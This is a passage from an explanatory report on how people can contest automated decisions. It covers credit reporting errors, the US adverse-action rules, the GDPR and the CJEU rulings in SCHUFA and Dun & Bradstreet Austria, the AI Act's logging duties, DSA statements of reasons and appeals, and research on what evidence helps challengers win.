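A handout published by the Utah Legislature gives a more reassuring account of the same study, putting the rate of serious errors at 2.2% and describing 97.8% of credit reports as "materially accurate". Its rate is lower because it counts reports instead of people. The volunteers had three reports each, or about 3,000 in all, so roughly 66 reports contained a serious error. Those reports belonged to roughly 50 people, about 5% of the volunteers. The 2.2% rate applies to a refusal based on one report, and the 5% rate applies when a person wants to know whether any of their reports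 has a serious mistake.

Neither is the error rate among people who were refused credit. That rate is probably higher, because an error that lowers someone's score also makes a refusal more likely.

The study may also have missed errors that volunteers overlooked, and it could measure an error's effect on a score only if the credit agency agreed to change the report. For its final report, the FTC followed up with people whose disputes had gone unresolved, and insideARM reports that most of them still believed at least one disputed item was wrong. Neither their belief nor an agency's refusal to change an item proves whether it was accurate.

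These figures are 14 years old and should be treated as historical. Newer complaint data cannot replace them, because complaints show how many people objected, not how many files were wrong. The CFPB's *Recent updates* include an annual report on how the three major agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, respond to complaints. In 2026 the bureau announced that it would end its voluntary publication of consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which leaves outsiders with less to study.

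### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give "specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The regulation's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and in a second circular the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not simply tick the nearest one if it did not accurately describe the real reason.

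The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The same day, it also withdrew a circular on how credit reporting agencies should investigate disputes and an opinion on what they must disclose to people who ask for their files.

The statutes, Regulation B and the official commentary are still in force, so a lender that uses a machine-learning model must still give accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the bureau's plain statement that a lender is not excused because its model is too complex to explain. A lender may now find it easier to argue that an approximate explanation is sufficient, but the commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, which counts against that argument.

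It is unclear whether the bureau has since changed its position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that repeats the old position. The CFPB's list of recent publications does not include this circular, though the list may not cover documents of this type. Liput's description also closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular. A refused applicant would be safer citing the regulation.

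Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking factor that disadvantaged a protected group. An amendment eliminated that test from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the notice of reasons, so someone refused because of their length of residence will get the same notice as before but can no longer use the regulation's effects test to challenge that factor. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS.

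### From SCHUFA to a refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

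In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. An employee's sign-off at a bank therefore does not free the agency from its duties. The ruling did not settle how much the agency has to explain.

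The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

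It had disclosed to CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit, so the explanation pointed to the opposite of what had happened to her.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to act on the decision. The city refused, on the ground that the agency had already given her enough. She then sued the city in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list included:

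- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. If the disclosed formula did not reproduce other people's scores, the agency had probably not used it for hers. The list resembles the second record that Zhao recommends for testing a log, although the agency would have supplied both the list and the explanation.

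### What the Court required

The Court held in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, so that she can contest the decision. The agency must provide this explanation even if its calculations are complex.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet the duty, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation that told CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

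For the refused car loan, such an explanation could read, "Without the late payment, we would have approved the loan. Paying off your cards would not have changed our decision." This would help the applicant more than the four phrases on an American notice, because it shows that the wrong entry decided the outcome. But the applicant would have to trust the lender's word. The Court did not specify which variations a company has to mention, so a company could choose harmless ones, as Huang and Grote warn.

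The Court also dealt with the contradictory scores. If the agency had made a separate profile of CK for the phone company, she could obtain it under her general right of access to her data. The agency would then have to explain why the profile's result differed from the one it had sent her. The general right of access also lets people check whether the underlying data are correct.

The Court found that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. A company that claims such a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same process applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

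In effect, the Court requires a faithful explanation, one that describes what the agency really did. The ruling does not give CK the means to check the explanation herself, but a judge with the formula and her data could recalculate the score. The weakness is that this takes years. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court had decided in CK's favour, and the Vienna court still had to determine what the agency must hand over.

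### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, which use it and are usually the operators.

| Article | Duty | Who must comply | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Design the system to log events automatically | Provider | Those who monitor the system, including the provider and deployer |
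| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider | Authorities that investigate |
| 26 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Deployer | Authorities that investigate |
| 26 | Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them | Deployer | Decision subject |
| 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if asked | Deployer | Decision subject |

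None of these articles gives a refused borrower a right to see the logs. Article 12 covers events that help identify risks and monitor how the system performs, so a log could comply without containing a reason for any particular refusal.

The six-month minimum is also short for a dispute. A company could have deleted its logs six months after refusing CK, long before any court asked for them. Other laws can require longer storage, and financial services law requires banks to keep the logs as part of their records. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months.

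Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR does not cover, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It can apply when a bank employee weighs an AI recommendation with other evidence before deciding. The applicant can ask what part the AI played. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only if the applicant considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

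Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The recitals of the omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Articles 12, 19 and 26 among the amended articles, so only their timing has changed.

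The AI Act's rules for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then can benefit from a grace period, and the omnibus clarifies its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the Act, the rules generally apply to such systems only once their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for some time without the logs they require.

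The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, its right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so a lender could argue that the right applies to nothing until December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, someone refused credit by an automated system has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

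### What applicants receive and what they can check

| Part of the record | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Usually up to four, in the notice or on request | An explanation of how the company used the person's data, on request |
| Data | The agency's credit file, free after a refusal based on it | The personal data the company holds, on request |
| Effect of different data | Not required | May form part of the explanation |
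| Formula and pass mark | Not required | Only as far as an authority or court allows |
| System logs | Not required | Not owed to the person under the AI Act |

In both systems, applicants can check the data better than any other part of the decision. They know whether they missed a payment and can often prove it with a bank statement. In the United States, apart from Colorado's new law, the clearest right is to see and dispute the credit agency's file. The EU's right is wider because it covers personal data that a company collected itself or generated, including a credit profile.

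Applicants can't check the reasons on their own in either system. An American whose notice lists "payment history" can't tell whether it was the main reason or one of four that resulted from the lender's choice of comparison. A European can get a clearer explanation, but it is just as hard to test. In both places, someone with legal power over the company has to inspect the scoring. The CJEU has set out how this works when a company claims a trade secret, while an American applicant would normally need a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation.

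The American notice has the advantage that it can reach people who would never think of asking for an explanation, because lenders have to send it or offer the reasons within 30 days. CK's is only one case, but it shows how long a company can resist a request for an explanation, even after losing in court.

An applicant whose credit file wrongly listed someone else's late payment could have the entry corrected in both the United States and the European Union. An applicant in the European Union could also ask whether the error had led to the refusal, which a US applicant might learn only by applying again.

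## Content removal notices under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires services that store users' content to send a "statement of reasons" when they restrict it. Users should get this automatically, whereas a European who is refused a loan has to ask for the reasons. Each statement covers one decision and gives the restriction and its ground, so it is a decision receipt, though the law does not require a signature. This is probably the largest system of compulsory decision receipts, since online platforms must also send a copy of each statement to a public database, which received 3.8 billion statements in the six months to early September 2026.

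### What a statement has to contain

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a service to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes their content, cuts off payments for it, or suspends their account or its service to them. This applies whether the content is illegal or only breaks the service's own terms. The user must receive the statement by the day the restriction starts. The service does not have to send one if it lacks the user's contact details or if the content is deceptive advertising sent in bulk.

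Suppose a user in Belgium offers a set of used kitchen knives for sale on a social network. Section 8 of the network's terms prohibits the sale of weapons but allows kitchen knives. The network's software takes the knives for weapons and removes the post. This invented statement follows:

| Required content | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction, with its area and duration where relevant | Permanent removal throughout the EU |
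| Facts and circumstances | The platform found the post itself; nobody reported it. "The post offers prohibited goods." |
| Use of automation | Software found the post and made the decision |
| Legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Terms, section 8. "The post violates our policy on restricted goods." |
| Ways to appeal | Complaint to the platform; certified dispute body; court |

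Every row has an entry, but the fourth only repeats the ground for removal instead of explaining how the post falls under it. If the entry had read "The photo shows knives, which are weapons", the seller could have replied that section 8 allows kitchen knives. As it is, the seller has to guess whether the problem was the blades, the ivory-coloured handles or something in the background.

Article 17 requires the information in a removal notice to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and enough for the user to appeal effectively. The law sets no benchmark for this (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*), so each platform decides how specific to be.

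### The public database

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 367 active platforms and 3,804,771,378 statements for the preceding 180 days, or about 245 statements a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Most of these statements concern product listings rather than speech. In a personal dashboard built from the same data, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, a few marketplaces account for most of the volume. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The 43% therefore mainly reflects how companies handle listings, and a social network's share can be very different.

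The public copy of the statement sent to the user leaves out the post and anything that would identify its author. Brandes went through all 35 fields and found none for the ways to appeal. The knife seller could not easily find their own statement among billions, so the database is of little use as an outside copy of an individual statement. It is meant for regulators and researchers who want to see what platforms do in general.

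### Vague categories and missing explanations

Each statement must have one of 17 categories, such as animal welfare or protection of minors. The database leaves out the post, so the category is often the best clue to what happened. The most common category is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

Platforms may choose the catch-all category to save effort, but Ranucci and colleagues also blame the list of categories. The knife post could go under "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" or under the catch-all, which has a subcategory for goods that a platform does not permit. The two overlap because breaking any specific rule in the terms also breaks the terms. Other decisions, such as removing a shop because its owner did not verify their identity, have no suitable category.

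Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories. The catch-all made up 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category, and saving effort would not explain that result. This is weak evidence, because a human reader who checked 75 passages agreed with only about one in eight of the model's catch-all labels. The overlap in the official list is stronger evidence because anyone can check it.

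Platforms can write a clear explanation in the free-text fields even when the list of categories is confusing. Yet Ranucci and colleagues report that nearly half the platforms studied in *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory label. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which platforms also omitted many of the optional details.

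Brandes read one statement from each of 25 randomly chosen platforms, nearly all from 2 November 2026. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. Under a stricter test, which counts only a fact about the particular item as an explanation, 24 had none. The one statement that passed both tests named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Its developer could check that claim and either dispute it or remove the permissions. Another platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", which narrows the possible reasons but doesn't tell the seller whether the picture was too dark, too small or out of focus.

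Some entries would pass a check for missing fields but did not contain the required information. In the compulsory field for the facts relied on, one platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty". Another explained that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the database would accept the upload.

The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. The sample also gives a national marketplace the same weight as a large social network, so 18 in 25 is not an estimate for all 3.8 billion statements. Brandes did not examine the statements as sent to users, which may have contained fuller explanations than the public copies.

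### Mismatches with the platforms' own reports

Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for the same kinds of decision. Since July 2025, the Commission has required them to use a common format, which makes the two sources easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them using 630 million statements that eight social networks submitted in the second half of 2025. The table shows, in millions, the actions that the platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

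| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

The first three pairs are reasonably close. For YouTube, the report has more than 170 times as many actions as the database, and for X the database has none. The exemption for bulk advertising might explain part of this, because a platform could count spam removals in its report without having to issue statements for them. It can't explain cases where the database has more actions than the report. Snapchat submitted 1.76 million statements for actions that followed reports of illegal content, but counted only 2,961 such actions in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms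 prepare the two sources through partly separate processes.

Users may still have received statements that are missing from the database, so the table does not prove that X left 20.9 million decisions unexplained. Because the platform writes both records, the same decisions could be missing from both even when the records match.

The labels for automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) had already noted this in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, so the new format did not fix the problem. The two platforms submitted about 237 million statements in the half-year. If they submitted as many in the period covered by the Commission's 43%, relabelling them all as fully automated would raise that figure by about six percentage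 points. X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as decisions about synthetic media, made without any automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Platforms must submit statements "without undue delay", and the Commission describes the database as working almost in real time. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was about 18 days and X's was about 31. X also submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period.

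*Trading nuance for scale?*, an earlier study of 439 million statements, concluded more favourably that researchers and civil society could use the database to examine platforms' conduct, despite its shortcomings. The later audits partly support this, because researchers found the mismatches using public data.

### Complaining to the platform

Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, as does someone who reported a post that the platform left online. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and software alone may not make it. Small companies are exempt from these complaint rules and from submitting statements to the database, but they must still give their users a statement.

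Users challenged 165 million decisions in this way in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A later analysis, *DSA appeals*, puts the rate at about 40% for the second half of 2025, using data mostly from TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google. Platforms report these figures themselves and do not all define a complaint in the same way. As with insurance appeals, the reversal rate is not the error rate.

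Even so, 50 million reversals is far more than the 431 decisions in which a tribunal questioned Robodebt. This may be partly because restoring a post costs a platform very little, whereas every debt the Australian department cancelled reduced the savings it had promised.

Complaints are still rare compared with decisions. Users made 165 million complaints in two years, while the database received 23 times as many statements of reasons in six months. Many of those statements concerned product listings, which sellers may have corrected and reposted instead of complaining.

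According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. Users who complain therefore usually have to argue from rules that the platform wrote, and they need to know which one it applied. Guessing also carries a small risk, because Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints, after a warning, from people who often make plainly unfounded ones. *DSA appeals* found that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded complaints than for unfounded reports about others.

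### Certified dispute bodies

A user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, with or without complaining to the platform first. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decisions aren't binding, and the user can still go to court.

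Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a year's work by one such body, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |
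| Review of the content, decision against the platform | 1,714 |
| Review of the content, decision for the platform | 1,193 |

Users therefore formally won 88% of cases. But in most of those cases nobody at the centre had seen the content, so a default decision is not evidence that the platform was wrong. When staff did review the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left online. For removals of restricted goods, the category in the knife example, it was 65%, based on 100 cases.

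People with suspended accounts fared worst. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but it received the content it needed in fewer than 150 of these disputes. Platforms often reply that they can't find the post, or send something else, such as the user's profile text. Article 17 requires a statement to include the facts behind a suspension, and a platform that really can't find the post has not kept the evidence for those facts. A better-worded statement would not help the dispute body in such a case.

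Winning a dispute doesn't always change what the platform does either. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left online, mostly hate speech, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. The centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which the platform then acted. It doesn't get consistent data on compliance, so it can't calculate an overall rate.

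Some users have got results. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. By contrast, TikTok had not removed an AI-altered news report about the war in Ukraine by mid-April, although the centre had found that the video broke TikTok's rules.

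### Whether the reasons help

Statements of reasons contributed to the 50 million reversals, because users can't complain about a demoted post if they don't know it was demoted. The time limit for complaints also starts only when the platform informs the user. A statement with a vague explanation can still alert the user and start the time limit, as long as it identifies the decision and tells the user where to appeal.

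It is much less clear that the reasons themselves help people win. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add an explanation or evidence when they appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If that is correct, those users could not have used even an excellent statement of reasons in their appeals, and the reversals would have come from the platform looking at the post again. The dispute bodies also decide by comparing the post with the rules, so they can decide a case when the statement is vague but not when the post is missing.

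A second look is enough for the knife seller, because a reviewer can see from the photo that these are kitchen knives. It may not be enough when the decisive fact lies outside the post. If the seller needed a licence for certain knives and had one, a reviewer with only the photo could still uphold the removal. The seller would have to send the licence, and would think to do so only if the statement of reasons mentioned that one was missing. A vague reason does the most harm in cases like this, and it may also discourage people from appealing at all.

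The evidence so far suggests that free appeals are the main source of corrections, and that the statement of reasons serves mostly to notify users that there is a decision to appeal. Outsiders can't use the database to measure how much a specific explanation adds, because they can't match its entries to users or their complaints. Platforms hold both sets of records, so they could compare how often users win appeals after specific and vague explanations.

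## Studies of what helps people overturn a decision

Courts publish more about the disputes they hear than platforms do, so researchers can compare the information challengers had with whether they won. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions and argues that people need access to evidence more than they need explanations.

### 168 legal challenges

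Stewart searched the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis for terms such as "automated decision" and "risk assessment", reviewed about 800 results, and added cases from regulators, academic surveys, journalists and campaign groups. The cases run from 2012 to 2025, are mostly American, and concern jobs, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits, credit and online platforms.

Stewart then coded how much evidence the challengers had obtained:

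- full access: the data that went into the system, its outputs, and either its logic or enough similar cases for comparison;
- partial access: the outputs, or a pattern visible in overall figures;
- no access: nothing beyond the decision and a basic explanation.

A challenge succeeded if it ended in a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a regulator's formal finding against the operator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

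| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

People got decisions overturned without evidence in only one case, when California in 2021 reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefit system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

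Stewart also rated the explanations that challengers had received. Among those with evidence, 94% succeeded after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. Because nearly everyone with evidence succeeded, a good explanation could have raised their success rate only slightly. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost, but four cases are too few to support a conclusion. Explanations may also have helped earlier, by alerting people that they had something to challenge.

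### Five types of failure

Stewart distinguishes five points at which a challenge can break down. The examples from the rent case are invented.

| Type of failure | What the person lacks | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A reason | The city refuses and does not say why |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | The letter says income is too high but gives no figure or source |
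| Evidence without a forum | Someone to hear the challenge | The tenant has a payslip, but the city has no appeals process |
| Forum without standards | Known criteria for success | An appeals officer can reject the payslip without saying what would be enough |
| Standards without remedies | A correction | The officer agrees with the tenant, but the city still doesn't pay |

Europe's certified dispute bodies for online content are an example of the last type, because platforms can ignore their decisions. Laws that require explanations deal only with opacity.

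Stewart classes missing evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases and opacity in only 7%. Stewart concedes that these shares are a poor measure of how often each problem occurs, because people who never learn why they were refused seldom sue. The figure of 126 is also hard to reconcile with the table of outcomes, where only 28 cases had no access at all. At least 98 of those 126 cases therefore had some access, so Stewart's label must include obstacles that the challengers overcame.

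### Selection, coding and the meaning of success

Stewart thinks selection almost certainly explains the gap in success rates and does not claim that evidence caused the victories. Lawyers turn away clients whose cases they can't prove. Plaintiffs who obtain documents and find nothing may drop the case before a court rules, while companies that fear what the documents reveal may settle.

The order of events in a US lawsuit can produce the same pattern. Plaintiffs usually get the defendant's documents only after a judge has declined to dismiss the case. So a weak claim that a judge dismisses early counts as a loss without access, while plaintiffs with stronger claims go on to get the documents. Some of the 17 unresolved cases without access will move to the group with access if a judge orders disclosure.

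Stewart's rule for borderline cases adds to the problem. Stewart coded plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as "the system penalizes applicants over 50", and no access if they said only that the system was biased. But courts are more likely to dismiss vague claims regardless of the plaintiffs' evidence, so this rule partly builds the result into the measurement.

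Stewart did all the coding alone. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same verdict on access in 47, which shows consistency but not whether anybody else would agree. The paper's text describes three lost cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as cases with access, but its appendix lists them as having none. Counting them as cases without access changes the success rate for that group from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14. The difference is small, but the discrepancy shows how easily a lost case can be classified either way.

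The successes in this study are also not all reversed decisions. The list includes a settlement over false advertising by DoNotPay, a company that sold a "robot lawyer". It lists CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria as a success with full access, although her dispute was not over. Robodebt appears as a single success, credited to the Royal Commission, so the list doesn't show how most people with a debt fared when they complained.

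The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the chances of a tenant who writes to the city. The cases do suggest that government agencies get evidence more often than people with a private lawyer or none. The agencies had at least partial access in all 34 of their resolved cases, while 9 of 32 in the other group had no access.

### Six lawsuits against platforms

All six challenges that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, for example, the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack sued over YouTube's recommendations. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that, to succeed, challengers need both evidence and a claim that the law recognises.

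The legal point is sound, but these cases are weak support for it. Courts decided all six on motions to dismiss, before the plaintiffs could demand documents, so it is hard to see how they had full access. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on an anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230. If the six belong in the bottom row of the table, the success rate without access falls to 1 in 17, and the study has no resolved case in which people with full access lost.

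### The correct, the warranted and the actual decision

Access to evidence helps only if the evidence can show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define what "wrong" means by comparing three decisions about the same person. For a loan, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse, they are as follows:

- The correct decision depends on what the applicant will do. It is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 otherwise.
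- The warranted decision depends on the applicant's true data, *x*. It is 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those data repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*. It is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

Suppose the bank requires a probability above 80%. These three applicants are invented:

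| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real probability, true data | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| Model's estimate, data on file | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Correct decision | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Warranted decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The bank's file on A includes a debt that belongs to someone else. Without that debt, the model would estimate 83%, so A can show that the bank should have approved the loan by its own standards. The file on B is accurate and the bank read it properly, but B is about to start a better-paid job and the system has no field for that, so B has to bring new evidence.

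C has the same false debt on file as A but would default after an unforeseeable accident. Refusing C happens to save the bank money, but C has as good a case against the refusal as A does. Nobody can tell the two apart when the bank decides, because nobody knows who will repay. A challenge therefore usually has to show that the decision was unwarranted, since the correct decision becomes clear only later, if at all.

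The framework holds the bank only to the bank's own standards, so an applicant who thinks 80% is too strict, or that the bank should not use postcodes, needs a different argument.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example of a correct refusal that a trivial change would have reversed. An applicant who learns of that change from a counterfactual explanation may mistakenly conclude that the refusal was wrong.

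Suppose applicants have a score between 0 and 1 that equals their real probability of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as twice the score for scores below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. The counterfactual explanation is that a score of 0.26 would have been enough, because the estimate would have been 0.52. The refusal was warranted, even though it seems absurd that a difference of 0.06 should matter so much. The model's error is approving people at 0.26, who have only a 26% chance of repaying.

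A further limitation of LIME, which estimates how each input affects the model's result in similar cases, is that it can expose a bad estimate where no nearby decision is wrong. At a score of 0.60, for example, LIME would show that this model's estimate falls as the score rises. That direction is plainly wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Such oddities also appear with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of 1,000 German loans. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The model was right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. An applicant would have had good reason to distrust the model, but would still have needed to show that this refusal was mistaken.

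A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that nearly always lead the model to the same decision. In the German data, one anchor was a poorly rated current account combined with a loan of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 matching cases. An applicant might object that people with good savings should get long loans. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a conflict also shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. However, the example they use to prove this involves an applicant whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If a rule is correct and does cover the applicant, a decision that breaks it is wrong. The applicant could show that from the rule and the refusal alone, without using the anchor.

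Huang and Grote ask only for evidence that should trigger a review, and the difference between 1,344 and 1,382 could well be enough for that. They also describe a case where a counterfactual explanation is useful without proving anything. A hospital's model predicts that a patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, but the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual connection doesn't apply to him. From the explanation, he can see that he should tell the hospital about his thalassaemia.

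### Stronger grounds and the rent record

Wrong data, overlooked evidence and disagreement among equally good models are stronger grounds because they concern the person's own case. The refused tenant's record helps with each to a different extent:

| Ground | What the record contributes | What the tenant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The figure of $2,610 and its source; the rule and its version | A payslip that lists the $300 of back pay |
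| Overlooked evidence | The claim that the income data were complete; the caseworker's sign-off | A document the system had no field for, and someone obliged to read it |
| Disagreement among models | Version 4.1 | Comparable models, which only the city could train and run |

Wrong data is the most powerful of these grounds. Since rule 12 is a simple limit, the tenant can check the corrected income against it on paper. With a statistical model, an applicant would need the operator to run the model on the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument for this ground also assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, so an applicant who has called the model unreliable can't easily rely on it.

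Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses all the facts as well as possible. That is a good reason to let people send documents containing overlooked evidence. But applicants choose what to send, and few will send a letter that weakens their case. The bank also has no model that covers the new facts, so the applicant has to persuade a person. In the rent case, the sign-off matters because it shows that a caseworker could have asked for more evidence.

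Disagreement among models is a reason to review a decision, but it does not show which models are wrong. Even when all the models agree, they can share a mistake. Where a fixed limit like the one in rule 12 settles the outcome, disagreement among models is irrelevant.

### A right to test the system

All three papers propose letting people test changed inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues would allow a limited number of "what-if" queries so that people can show that corrected data would change the result. They think the GDPR arguably gives Europeans this right already, although the EU's top court did not go that far in CK's case.

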